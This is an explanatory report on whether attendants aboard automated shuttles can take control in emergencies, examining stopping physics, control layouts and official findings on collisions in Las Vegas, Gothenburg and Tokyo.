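# Whether an onboard attendant can take control of an automated shuttle in an emergency

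## What an onboard attendant is and what an emergency demands

An automated shuttle is a small electric bus that drives itself along a route that engineers have mapped. Cities, universities and transit companies have run them since the mid-2010s, often to cover the last stretch between a station and people's homes or offices. Most hold 8 to 15 passengers and travel at 15 to 25 km/h, and many have no steering wheel or pedals. Nearly all carry an attendant, who supervises the driving and may intervene when something goes wrong. Companies and researchers also call attendants operators, stewards or hosts. A safety driver has the same duty but sits in a normal driver's seat, with a wheel and pedals.

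The Navya Arma, a French model, is a typical automated shuttle. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), describes a vehicle with 11 seats, standing room for 4 people and a speed cap of 25 km/h. Its two ends are symmetrical, so either can be the front. Eight lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, detect objects up to 40 metres away in ideal conditions, and the shuttle continuously checks what it senses against a stored map. In automated mode it could not leave its mapped path, even to get round a stopped car. Everyday speeds can be well below the cap. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) studied a route in Linköping, Sweden, where the everyday speed was about 13 km/h.

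### Why a driverless vehicle carries an attendant

Cregger, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles*, reviewed the field for the US Department of Transportation. They list operation with no driver aboard among the common features of these shuttles, and they also report an attendant on every deployment they surveyed. (One older service they describe, the Dutch ParkShuttle, did run without attendants, but it followed magnets set into its roadway.)

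Shuttles carry attendants partly for technical reasons. Cregger and colleagues regarded the shuttles of 2018 as prototypes that might need frequent help, and noted that a shuttle might not be able to tell a pedestrian from a bag blowing in the wind. Some jurisdictions also require a person aboard by law. Passengers have reasons to want an attendant too. Attendants answer questions and work the ramps on some models, and many people dislike the idea of riding with no staff aboard. A survey cited by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found two-thirds of respondents willing to ride a driverless bus with an attendant and 13 percent willing to ride with nobody in charge aboard.

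The attendant's wage, however, cancels much of the saving that makes a driverless bus attractive, so many projects treat the job as temporary, and the equipment reflects this. Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), in *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, examined three pilot services in and around Hamburg and found that all three had retrofitted the attendant's workstation, including the screens and controls needed in an emergency, into a vehicle designed without one.

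Official sources nonetheless describe that role confidently. The Volpe Center, the transport department's research centre, says in its summary *Cities Around the Country Are Piloting Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (2018) that the attendant is there "to take control if there is an emergency".

### Automation levels and the human in the loop

How much a vehicle needs such a person depends, in principle, on its level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard most of the industry uses, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving. That person must "constantly supervise", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At Level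 4 the automated driving system (the sensors, software and actuators together) does all the driving within limited conditions, such as one mapped route in fair weather. It will not require anyone to take over, according to SAE International's public chart (2021). If it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a reasonably safe state such as a full stop.

Shuttles fall between the two. In *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*, Hong, Klauer and colleagues (2022) tested the EZ10 on public roads. Its French manufacturer, EasyMile, advertised the shuttle as capable of Level 4 in certain conditions, but the researchers expected to operate it at Level 2. It ran slower than they had expected, the automation disengaged often, and the attendant had to intervene regularly. They concluded that the EZ10 had not reached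 Level 4 on moderately complex routes. An attendant on such a vehicle has roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver, but lacks the seat, wheel and pedals that the Level 2 definition assumes.

Supporters of this arrangement say that it keeps a "human in the loop", meaning that if the automation fails, a person who is watching will catch the failure before it does harm. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, rejects that claim for automated vehicles in general. It argues that people make poor safety drivers because they need time to work out what is happening around the vehicle, and because most have no formal training on the system they are supposed to take over from. The lack of training applies less to shuttles, since the Linköping attendants held bus licences and had taken a four-day course from the manufacturers. But even a well-trained attendant who has been looking elsewhere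 needs time to take in the scene.

Koopman and Osyk (2019) take a more conditional view in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They hold that a developer can argue for human supervision but must account for the "practical effectiveness of human supervisors" rather than assume it. They require that the supervisor be alert and able to respond in time, handle the failure adequately, and face failures of a kind that a human can supervise at all. The last condition concerns the vehicle more than the person. If a shuttle swerves without warning a metre from a cyclist, even an attentive attendant cannot react in time.

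### Stopping, driving and warning

"Taking control" covers at least three different actions, and they work against different hazards.

The simplest is the emergency stop. On the Navya Arma, pressing one of two buttons on the wall turns off the motor, applies three types of brakes and switches on the hazard lights. This works when the danger comes from the shuttle's own motion and there is enough road left to stop, for example when the shuttle is heading for a person its sensors have missed or rolling towards a red light without slowing. The button cannot steer the shuttle or move it out of the way of another vehicle, such as a truck reversing towards it. A sudden stop can also injure passengers who are standing or not wearing a belt.

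Driving in manual mode is the only action that can move the shuttle away from an approaching vehicle, or clear of a junction where it has stalled. The attendant drives with the device the manufacturer supplied. Schrank and colleagues found a fixed joystick at one Hamburg service, a control panel hung round the attendant's neck at another and an Xbox game controller, also worn round the neck, at the third. Attendants use these devices mainly for routine work such as passing badly parked cars, when the shuttle is stationary and there is no time pressure. In an emergency, the attendant has to take hold of the device, switch modes, check that the space behind or beside the shuttle is clear and then steer correctly under pressure. If a child runs out a few metres ahead, these steps take too long, and the stop button is the better choice.

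The third action is to warn somebody else, by horn, by gesture or by banging on the window. It suits hazards that another person controls, such as a driver who is reversing without looking, but it doesn't help with a fallen branch or a fault in the shuttle's own steering. It also works only if the other person notices the warning, understands it and reacts. The attendant cannot count on the shuttle to give the warning itself. Cregger and colleagues point out that a shuttle may have a horn but no programming to use it when something backs towards it. On the Arma the attendant sounds the horn from the handheld controller, so an attendant without the controller in hand can neither sound the horn nor steer.

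Navya's Arma shuttle had an intercom to a control centre in Lyon, where staff could watch the shuttle's cameras live. Navya could in theory have driven the shuttle from there, but did not because the network delay made remote driving unsafe.

### The chain of an intervention

To take any of the three actions, the attendant must notice the hazard, judge that the automation will not cope with it, choose an action, reach the control, activate it and then wait for the vehicle to respond. These steps happen one after another, so their times add up, and the intervention fails if any step fails.

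An attendant may not notice an emergency. Schrank and colleagues distinguish interventions that the automation requests from those that the attendant starts unprompted. A request alerts the attendant to a problem, but a hazard that the sensors miss produces no request, so the attendant has to be looking in the right direction to see it. Ahlström and colleagues fitted all eight Linköping attendants with eye-tracking glasses and decided beforehand which directions a safe driver would need to check at six places on the route. Where a glance was necessary, the attendants failed to look left in 21 percent of cases, right in 38 percent and to the rear in 58 percent. Eye trackers do not capture peripheral vision, so the attendants may have been aware of more than they looked at. Even so, they would often have taken a while to see a truck approaching from behind.

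An attendant has difficulty judging when to intervene because the shuttle usually brakes for obstacles on its own. Pressing the button at every obstacle would make the service useless, so it is sensible to wait and see whether the shuttle slows down, but waiting uses up the time available in a real emergency. Good information shortens the wait, and some attendants lack it. When Schrank and colleagues asked the Hamburg attendants how clear the state of the system was to them, the average was 4.6 out of 5 at one service and 1.7 at another. Only three people answered at each, so the figures describe only those workplaces, but a difference of that size suggests that design can make this judgement easier or harder.

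An attendant can judge the danger correctly and still choose the wrong action. If a truck is reversing toward the shuttle, pressing the stop button wastes time and cannot help, because the shuttle stays in the truck's path. How quickly the attendant can reach a control depends on where they are standing. The Arma's stop buttons are on either side of the central window opposite the doors, so an attendant helping a passenger at the far end has further to go. The emergency stop takes a single press, but to steer the Arma in manual mode, the attendant must first press an "operator presence" button.

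The chance of completing all six steps can be much lower than the chance of completing any one of them. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). The 95 percent figure is invented, and real steps are not independent, since a person who notices late will also choose in haste. But at any success rate below 100 percent, the same calculation gives the chain a lower chance of success than a single step.

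### How far a shuttle travels before it stops

The last link, waiting for the vehicle, obeys simple physics. A vehicle that brakes for a hazard covers a total distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the rate at which they slow it. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, at full speed. The second is the braking distance proper.

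A shuttle travelling at 18 km/h (5 metres per second) with brakes that slow it at 3 m/s² has a braking distance of 5² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 4.2 metres, whether a person or the automation applies the brakes. If a person takes 2 seconds to apply them, the shuttle first travels another 10 metres and stops after about 14. If the automation takes 0.2 seconds, the shuttle first travels 1 metre and stops after about 5. Both delays are illustrative, and measured takeover times vary with the task and the study's definition of takeover.

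At shuttle speeds, then, the vehicle covers most of the attendant's stopping distance before the brakes act. Reacting one second sooner would shorten the stop by 5 metres. Brakes twice as strong would shorten it by about 2 metres and would be more likely to throw standing passengers to the floor. Low speed helps, as the designers intended, but it helps the automation more than the attendant, because the automation will normally brake for a hazard it has detected before the attendant can react. The attendant is useful mostly when the automation has missed or misread a hazard, and in those cases the vehicle has not yet begun to slow.

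The same formula gives the time budget, which is the time from when someone could first notice a hazard to the last moment when action could still prevent harm. For a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead of this shuttle and stays there, the budget is about 3.2 seconds. At 10 metres it is about 1.2 seconds, so if the attendant needs 2 seconds to act, the shuttle will hit the pedestrian at full speed. At 12 metres, with the same attendant, the shuttle still hits the pedestrian, but at about 13 km/h instead of 18, which may well make the injury less severe.

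If a truck reverses at 1 metre per second towards a stationary shuttle 6 metres away, the attendant has six seconds to respond. That is plenty of time to shout or sound the horn, and possibly enough to drive clear if the controller is already in the attendant's hand.

### Oversight on paper and in practice

Nominal oversight is the supervision set out in a permit, policy or job description. Navya's training booklet, for instance, made the attendant responsible for the security of both passengers and pedestrians. Practical oversight is the supervision that a person can deliver with the view, controls, training and time they have. The two can differ. SAE International defines a party's "role" as what it is expected to do, even if it does something else, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A shuttle can therefore have a formal supervisor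 while nobody aboard can prevent a particular collision.

Whether that happened in a given case depends on whether the attendant, with the controls available, could have changed the outcome in time. Anyone who concludes that they could has to identify the action and show that there was time for it. Being present, qualified and awake is not enough, and neither is taking some action. For example, a log may record pressing the emergency stop as an intervention even though the shuttle was already braking and would have stopped in the same place anyway.

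## Las Vegas 2017, where the controller was stored out of reach

On 8 November 2017 an attendant in Las Vegas pressed the emergency stop of a shuttle that was already about to stop by itself. Eleven seconds later a truck reversed into the shuttle. Nobody was hurt, and the truck pushed one fibreglass panel about 3 centimetres out of line. The attendant was trained and alert and had seen the truck reversing from some way off, but he did not prevent the collision.

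The shuttle was a Navya Arma on its first day carrying the public. Keolis North America, a transit company, ran it on a 0.6-mile (1 km) downtown loop that had only right turns. The city was a partner in the project, and the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, sponsored it. According to the NTSB, seven passengers and the attendant were aboard.

### How the collision happened

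Just after noon the shuttle turned onto South 6th Street, where a delivery driver was backing a truck with a 38-foot refrigerated trailer into an alley. He saw the shuttle turn. He told investigators that he knew it was automated, had seen it on test runs nearby and had no concerns about sharing a road with it.

Navya's incident report, which the NTSB compared with the camera footage and accepted, gives the distances. The shuttle's sensors picked up the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. (The NTSB puts the lidars' range at 40 metres in ideal conditions and does not explain the difference.) The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle in its path. At 3.1 metres, when the shuttle was moving at 0.249 metres per second (about half a mile per hour), the attendant pressed one of the stop buttons on the wall. The truck kept coming.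 The attendant and the passengers waved, and the attendant slapped the window with his palm, but the truck's right front tyre hit the lower left front of the shuttle.

Pressing the button barely changed where the shuttle stopped. The shuttle was 10 centimetres from its programmed stopping distance, and at that speed even very gentle braking would have stopped it within that space. The attendant told investigators he had pressed the button as a precaution.

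If the truck closed the remaining 3 metres in 11 seconds, its average speed was about 0.27 metres per second, or 1 km/h. The driver did not see the collision coming because he was looking the other way. He had glanced right, seen the shuttle halfway down the street and assumed that it would stop a "reasonable" distance from him. He then looked left, saw a pedestrian in the alley and waited for the pedestrian to clear. He looked right again just as his truck hit the shuttle.

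The truck driver could probably have seen the shuttle, although a passenger says on the recording, "Oh, he can't see this". Investigators placed the truck and some objects the size of the shuttle roughly where the two vehicles had been in the crash. From the driver's seat, an investigator could see parts of the stand-in shuttle through the windows and in the mirrors on the right. Police cited the truck driver for backing into an exit-only alley.

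The attendant could see the truck for more than 11 seconds. If the shuttle braked steadily from its speed cap of 25 km/h, slowing down took at least another 7 seconds, and longer if it started from a lower speed, as it probably did. For most of that time he had no reason to act, because the shuttle was slowing as it should for a truck manoeuvring ahead. The situation became an emergency only when the truck kept moving after the shuttle had stopped.

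### What the wall buttons and the controller could do

The attendant had two sets of controls, one on the wall and one on a handheld controller. On the day of the crash, the controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment, and he never took it out.

| Action | Control | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the motor, apply three types of brakes and flash the hazard lights | Either emergency stop button | Wall opposite the doors |
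| Call Navya's control centre in France | Intercom button | Wall, beside the touch screen |
| Enter manual mode | "Operator presence" button | Controller |
| Steer | Controller, in manual mode | Controller |
| Sound the horn or a buzzer | Controller | Controller |
| Apply the emergency brake | Controller, or letting go of its central control button | Controller |
| Disable propulsion | "Standby" button | Controller |
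| Flash the hazard lights without stopping | Both turn-signal buttons together | Controller |
| Return to automated mode | "Operator presence" and "autonomous drive" together | Controller |

The shuttle brakes when the attendant lets go of the control button, and railways have long used similar safeguards. The shuttle stops if the attendant drops the controller or collapses, which is the right default in most emergencies. But this makes it harder to back away from a truck, because the shuttle also stops if the attendant's thumb slips off the button.

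The controls on the wall could only stop the shuttle or call someone on another continent for help. With the controller in storage, the attendant could warn the truck driver only by waving and shouting.

Keolis expected attendants to use the controller often. They used it to drive the shuttle on and off a tow truck, park it and move it around the storage yard. They could also use it on the route to steer around a stopped car. None of these jobs is urgent, so the attendant has time to fetch the controller from the end of the compartment. In an emergency, fetching it uses up seconds that the attendant may need.

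### Sounding the horn

The NTSB concluded that the attendant's poor access to the controller limited his ability to sound the horn, and that a horn would have attracted the driver's attention more effectively.

Sounding the horn could well have prevented the collision. Unlike waving, a horn can alert someone who is facing the other way, and the driver described his hearing as good. A truck moving at 1 km/h stops within a very short distance once its driver brakes. If the driver had needed 3 seconds to hear the horn, understand that it was meant for him and brake, the attendant would have had about 8 seconds after the shuttle stopped to open the storage space, take out the controller and find the right button. That looks possible for someone who knows exactly where everything is, and sounding the horn would have been easy with the controller already in hand.

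However, the shuttle may have already sounded a horn. A Keolis representative told Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation, that the shuttle had honked automatically as the truck moved closer. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, John Moreno, speaking for AAA, said that Navya's shuttles emit audible warnings but that he could not yet say how the warning had worked that day. The NTSB's investigators heard "an auditory signal" on the recording just before the sound of the crash but did not identify it. It might have come from the shuttle or from the truck's reversing alarm, which was working when they inspected the truck four days later.

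A driver who had ignored the shuttle's automatic horn might also have ignored a manual one. The manual horn still had a better chance of working, because an attendant could have sounded it sooner and held it down, making it obvious that something was wrong. But the evidence does not establish whether the driver heard any warning from the shuttle, so nobody can say how likely he was to respond to a second one.

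One of the passengers was Jeff Zurschmeide, a freelance technology writer. In his Digital Trends article, *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas*, he recommended that Navya and Keolis give the attendant a horn. The attendant had one, but it was in storage, and Zurschmeide did not know it existed, even though he had watched the whole incident.

### Reversing away

Zurschmeide also thought that most human drivers would have put the vehicle into reverse. He wrote that he had looked and seen about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty street behind the shuttle. That would have been more than enough, because the truck was moving so slowly that backing up one metre would have gained nearly 4 seconds, and the driver was about to look to his right again.

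Another passenger, quoted by the motoring website The Drive, believed that the shuttle could not reverse, but Moreno said that it could. Both could be right if the passenger meant what the automation would do. The Arma can travel in either direction, but according to Zurschmeide it was not programmed to back away from an approaching vehicle. Moreno said that events had moved too quickly for the shuttle to do more than stop. A missing instruction is a more plausible explanation than a lack of time, because eleven seconds is a long time for a computer.

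That left the attendant. To reverse, he had to

- fetch the controller from its storage space,
- bring the shuttle out of the emergency stop,
- press "operator presence" to enter manual mode,
- make sure that nobody was behind the shuttle, and
- drive backwards while holding down the control button.

The most important unknown is how long the second step, releasing the brakes and restarting the motor, takes. The NTSB describes what the stop button does but not how to undo it or how long that takes. Once he had pressed the button, an attendant with the controller in hand could probably still have backed the shuttle away if the step takes 2 seconds, but not if it takes 15. Pressing the button may therefore have made matters slightly worse, because the shuttle would have stopped anyway and the press added a step to the only manoeuvre that could have moved it out of the way. It would be unfair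 to hold this against the attendant. He told investigators that his first concern was to stop the shuttle, and a moment before it stopped he could not be certain that it would.

The amount of space behind the shuttle is nearly as uncertain. Zurschmeide's remark is useful, but he was a passenger estimating a distance, and he did not say when he looked. The shuttle's rear-facing camera recorded 33 seconds of video, including the 25 seconds before the impact. The NTSB used that footage to time the collision but did not describe the traffic in it or report any other check of the road behind.

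The attendant said that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not designed or intended for emergencies. Given what he knew, staying put was defensible. The truck was moving at 1 km/h and was going to dent a panel, but he might have hit a cyclist if he had reversed in a hurry, with an unfamiliar view and seven people aboard. It remains unproven that he could have reversed out of danger, either as Keolis ran the shuttle that day or with the controller in his hand.

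### Stopping sooner

If the shuttle had stopped further from the truck, the attendant might not have needed to do anything else. After the NTSB published its findings, Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, sided with the truck driver and argued that the shuttle had come too close before it stopped. The NTSB's account of the cause partly supports that argument, because a central part of it is that the driver expected more room than the shuttle left him.

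The attendant could have created that room with the wall button. If the shuttle was slowing steadily from 25 km/h and he had pressed the button 10 metres from the truck, it would have been moving at about 3.5 metres per second. With emergency braking at 3 m/s², it would have stopped in about 2 metres, leaving 8 metres to the truck instead of 3. The truck, at its average speed, would have taken about 18 seconds to cover the extra 5 metres. The starting speed and the braking rate are assumptions, and a slower shuttle would have stopped slightly further away. The truck driver turned to look right at the moment of impact. With 18 more seconds he would probably have looked in time, or finished the manoeuvre.

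This is the most convincing of the alternatives because it needs no controller, no manual mode and no clear road behind. Its weakness is that the attendant would have had to recognise that 3 metres would not be enough while the shuttle was braking normally for a truck it had plainly detected. He was better placed than most people to see this, having driven 40-foot motorcoaches in Utah for about three years, and anyone who has manoeuvred a vehicle that long knows that the front swings out as the rear turns in. But an attendant who stops the shuttle early whenever a vehicle ahead is manoeuvring will stop it constantly on a downtown street, usually unnecessarily.

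The 3-metre margin applied to any obstacle, whether it was a parked car or a truck reversing towards the shuttle. Navya could have dealt with the problem more reliably by setting a larger margin for approaching vehicles, which would have given the truck driver room without requiring the attendant to predict anything.

### Hosts or back-up drivers

Keolis had told the US government that its attendants would be able to take control. The Arma has no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator pedal, so it did not meet all the federal safety standards for motor vehicles, and Keolis needed permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to import it temporarily. In its application, filed in August 2017, Keolis described the attendants as drivers. According to the NTSB, Keolis reported that people trained in all aspects of the vehicle's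 operation would be aboard whenever it ran, in a position to take control if needed, and that the vehicle was fully equipped for this in manual mode. NHTSA approved the import on 18 September. In its application for a Nevada testing permit, Keolis also affirmed that the vehicle could alert its operator to take control if the technology failed.

Most of what Keolis told NHTSA was accurate in a narrow sense. The attendant was aboard and trained, and the equipment for manual driving was in the same small compartment. But Keolis left out how quickly he could take control. Its statement would apply equally to an attendant who needed half a minute and one who needed 2 seconds, and that difference was decisive in Las Vegas. The Nevada alert would not have helped either, because nothing had failed. The shuttle detected the truck, braked and stopped where Navya had programmed it to stop.

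Keolis's own policy is harder to reconcile with the statement. The attendant said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matches what Keolis told the NTSB about its policy. If that was the policy, "take control if needed" could only have referred to situations that were not emergencies, such as a badly parked car. NHTSA's staff would have had no reason to read it that way.

Public descriptions of the job conflicted too. After the crash, Keolis confirmed to Consumer Reports that the person aboard could take manual control when needed. A company spokesperson quoted by TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, said operators were there "to act more as hosts than back-up drivers". Zurschmeide compared the attendant to an elevator operator, someone passengers find reassuring but do not really need. After the pilot program ended, Urbanism Next, which studies how new technology changes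 cities, described the operator as "poised to override vehicle functions in an emergency" with a converted Xbox controller.

Navya, AAA and the city all required an attendant aboard to supervise the shuttle and intervene if necessary. But Keolis's arrangements on 8 November best fit the description of the attendant as a host, since someone who is mainly there to welcome passengers doesn't need a controller within reach.

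Lack of training does not explain the outcome. The attendant held a commercial driver's licence. He told investigators that he had trained on the shuttle for 10 days with a French engineer and Keolis staff, and had joined the Las Vegas team for more training three weeks before the crash. The NTSB dates the 10 days to January 2018, which must be an error because it is two months after the collision. January 2017 would fit the order of events, although the agency has not said so. (Its web page *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also gets the date of the crash wrong, giving it as 18 November.) The NTSB does not say whether he ever practised leaving an emergency stop and driving away under time pressure. He would have had little reason to practise this under a policy that ruled out manual mode in emergencies.

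### The NTSB's finding and Keolis's remedy

City officials said on the day of the collision that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do". They also pointed out that the truck lacked the shuttle's sensors, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas*. On this view, the collision was a human mistake, and the automation had done as much as it could to avoid it.

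In July 2019, the NTSB published a conclusion that was less favourable to the project. It found that the collision probably happened because the truck driver reversed into the alley and counted on the shuttle to leave him enough room to finish. As a contributing factor, it named the fact that the attendant was not "in a position to take manual control" when the emergency arose.

That wording is close to the opposite of what Keolis had told NHTSA. It also focuses on the attendant, although the failing was mostly his employer's. He was standing in the shuttle watching the truck, but he was in no position to take control because the controller was in storage and company policy said manual mode was not for emergencies. The NTSB does not assign blame, and it would be a mistake to read its finding as a criticism of his conduct.

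Keolis responded by requiring attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. This was a sensible change that cost nothing, and it meant that an attendant facing the same truck after November 2017 could have sounded the horn within a second or two of deciding to.

The new rule did much less for reversing, because it removed only the first step of that manoeuvre. The attendant still had to get out of the emergency stop, enter manual mode, check behind and drive. More importantly, the NTSB reports no change to the policy that manual mode was not for emergencies, and no new training in using it that way. An attendant who followed both rules would have had the controller available but no authority to drive out of danger with it. "Available" is also a loose requirement, since the controller could be in the attendant's hand or on a seat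 at the other end of the compartment. Later services in Hamburg were stricter and hung the controls round the attendant's neck.

Keolis may have been right about manual mode. Driving a bus with a game controller, under pressure and with passengers aboard, can easily turn a minor collision into a serious injury, and a company could reasonably decide that its attendants should only stop the shuttle. Under that policy, however, the attendant cannot take control in an emergency in the ordinary sense, and regulators should be told so. If attendants may only stop the shuttle and sound the horn, the horn button should be on the wall next to the stop button, where they can reach it without a controller.

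A company that wants attendants to drive out of danger needs to measure how long it takes them. Keolis could have done this in an afternoon in its storage yard by timing an attendant who started with the controller in its required place, pressed the emergency stop, checked behind and reversed 3 metres. The result would show whether 11 seconds is enough. The NTSB published no such test and did not recommend one.

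The people running the pilot drew other lessons. A presentation on the project, hosted by the Transportation Research Board, a US body that promotes transport research, listed what they would do differently: contact police and other emergency services earlier, manage the kerb better and educate the drivers who would share the road with the shuttle. The last two are directly relevant to a delivery truck backing across a street. They might well prevent more collisions than a better-placed controller would, by making it less likely that the attendant has to intervene.

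The shuttle went on to carry 32,827 riders over the year of the pilot, according to AAA.

### A reversing pickup in Gothenburg

Keolis had a similar collision in Sweden, in which the attendant had much less time. On 4 June 2021, a pickup backed out of a parking space and struck a Keolis Navya Arma travelling in automated mode at about 16 km/h through Lindholmen, a business district of Gothenburg. The tow hook left a dent near the shuttle's rear door and a hole in the body. Nobody was hurt. The attendant stopped the shuttle manually, and the pickup's driver accepted responsibility.

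These details come from The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents. Its only source is Keolis's own report to the Swedish Transport Agency, which the register obtained through a public records request. Other sources confirm the setting but not the collision. The Urban Mobility Observatory (2021), a European Union information service, describes a Keolis trial at Lindholmen on a 1.8 km route, planned to last four and a half months. Sustainable Bus, a trade publication, reports that the trial used two Navya shuttles and began on 18 January 2021. On that schedule, it would have ended around the beginning of June, so the collision came at the very end of the trial.

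It is unclear from the register whether the attendant stopped the shuttle before or after the pickup hit it, but the stop did not prevent the collision. At 16 km/h a shuttle covers 4.4 metres every second. If the attendant needed 1 second to press the button and the brakes slowed the shuttle at 3 m/s², it would have travelled nearly 8 metres before stopping. A pickup parked beside the road looks like any other parked vehicle until it moves, and it can then reach a passing shuttle in less time than the attendant needs to stop it.

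Keeping the controller within reach, as Keolis had required in Las Vegas since 2017, would probably not have helped here. The shuttle was already moving when the pickup came out from the side, so the attendant had no time to switch to manual mode and steer, and hardly any to sound the horn. Stopping was the only action quick enough to try, and it could work only if the shuttle stopped before reaching the pickup's path or the pickup's driver noticed the shuttle and braked.

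## Tokyo and Whitby 2021, two crashes under manual control

The Navya shuttles in Las Vegas and Gothenburg were driving themselves when other vehicles hit them. The first official explanations of two crashes in 2021, in Tokyo and in Whitby, Ontario, were that a person had been driving. This was correct for Whitby, but investigators later found that the Tokyo shuttle had been in automated mode, with an attendant who could start it and slow it down but could not steer or accelerate.

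### Toyota's two accounts

The Tokyo shuttle was a Toyota e-Palette, an electric vehicle 5.3 metres long with a top speed of 19 km/h. Up to 11 of them circled the Olympic and Paralympic athletes' village day and night, with Toyota employees as attendants. At about 2 pm on 26 August 2021, one was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo player, walked onto the pedestrian crossing. He and the shuttle collided, and he fell. According to BBC's *Tokyo 2020*, he missed his 81 kg event because of cuts and bruises.

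Toyota (2021) suspended the service and apologised the next day. Its chief executive, Akio Toyoda, answered questions in an online video. According to Autoblog's report of his account, the shuttle had stopped at the junction and was about to turn, with the attendant steering it manually by joystick, when it hit the athlete at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyoda added that the accident showed autonomous vehicles to be "not yet realistic for normal roads", but the crash is weak support for that conclusion because, by his account, a person was driving.

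On 30 August Toyota published a longer account, which did not mention a joystick. In this account, the shuttle detected a person in the junction and stopped. The attendant checked that it was safe and started it again. He then looked round the junction and began to slow the shuttle manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the attendant "also applied the emergency brakes", but the collision happened before the shuttle had fully stopped. A reader would assume that the attendant hit the emergency stop before the shuttle hit the athlete.

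### What the shuttle recorded

Japan's transport ministry and national police agency chose the collision for an official inquiry. *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), the report of the accident investigation committee for automated vehicles, reconstructs it from the shuttle's data and onboard video. Kitazono and the traffic guide at the crossing declined to take part, and the committee could not interview the attendant. Times in the table count back from the moment the shuttle came to rest.

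| Seconds before the stop | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | A traffic guide holds out a baton to keep pedestrians back |
| 9.1 | With the shuttle almost at a standstill, the attendant presses GO |
| 5 | The attendant looks towards Kitazono, who is on the pavement |
| 4 | The shuttle enters the crossing, and Kitazono turns to cross |
| 2.2 | The attendant presses SLOW DOWN at about 6 km/h |
| 1.3 | Sensors detect Kitazono within 50 cm, and normal automatic braking begins |
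| 1.0 | Sensors detect him within 30 cm, and emergency automatic braking begins |
| 0 | The shuttle comes to rest, after the contact |
| 0.85 after | The attendant presses the emergency stop |

Toyota's order of events is correct except at the end. The attendant pressed the emergency stop when the shuttle was already stationary, so the button played no part in the braking. In Las Vegas, too, the attendant's press made almost no difference to where the shuttle stopped. In Tokyo, the press caused a loss of data because the button cut every source of power. The automated driving system saved its data in batches and lost power before it had copied the last one. Basic records of speed, braking and button presses survived, but the detailed record of what the sensors had detected did not.

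The committee also found that the attendant pressed GO just before the shuttle stopped completely, whereas in both of Toyota's accounts the shuttle stopped first.

The speed Toyoda gave is harder to check, because the committee did not publish one for the moment of contact. The shuttle was doing about 6.3 km/h when it began to slow, 1.6 seconds before it stopped. Kitazono's measured walking speed was 1.2 metres per second, so he would have covered the last 30 cm in a quarter of a second, which puts the contact about 0.7 seconds before the stop. If the shuttle braked steadily, it was moving at nearly 3 km/h on contact. This rough estimate suggests that Toyoda's figure was only a little low.

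His description of the controls was badly wrong. In automated mode, the attendant had two touch-screen buttons, GO and SLOW DOWN, and a physical emergency stop. "Manual control" was accurate only in the sense that a person had pressed GO. The automation then steered along a preset line and accelerated to the speed set for that stretch.

### What pressing GO switched off

Near a crossing, the e-Palette normally braked for anyone on the crossing or the pavement beside it. Guides stood on that pavement all day, so the shuttle would never have got across if it had braked for them. Toyota therefore left the decision to the attendant, who could press GO to stop the system checking the pavement. The shuttle still braked for anything on its half of the crossing until it reached the crossing. It also braked for anything in its path, including a margin of about 30 cm on each side, and anything that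 came within 50 cm of its front or sides.

Kitazono was on the pavement, so the system took no account of him until he was half a metre away. The committee considered it reasonable to leave watching pedestrians on the pavement to the attendant, since it knew of no system in practical use in 2019 that could reliably predict whether a pedestrian was about to cross. But this arrangement made the attendant the only safeguard if somebody stepped off the kerb.

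When the attendant pressed GO, Kitazono was walking along the pavement and a guide was signalling pedestrians to wait. Guides had repeatedly asked attendants to drive through promptly while the guides held people back. The committee thought it would have been difficult to foresee at that moment that Kitazono would cross. It added that the attendant could probably have seen Kitazono turn if he had let the shuttle stop completely and looked around for about 5 seconds.

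The next opportunity came 4 seconds before the stop, when Kitazono did turn. The committee allowed the attendant 0.6 to 1 second to react, the time a driver with ordinary pedals needs, and concluded that he pressed SLOW DOWN about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late. It warned that these numbers were approximate.

Even then, SLOW DOWN did not slow the shuttle at once. To avoid throwing standing passengers off balance, the system moved gradually from acceleration to braking, so the speed rose from 6.1 to 6.3 km/h over about 0.6 seconds, in which the shuttle travelled about a metre. This delay added to the attendant's own reaction time, and he could avoid it only by choosing the other button.

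It is not known whether using the emergency stop at that point would have prevented the contact. The committee tried to simulate it, but Toyota did not supply figures for how quickly the brakes take hold, saying that these vary with the road and the vehicle. Stopping sooner would also have left the shuttle across the crossing in front of a man who could not see it, so he might still have walked into its side, though with less risk of injury.

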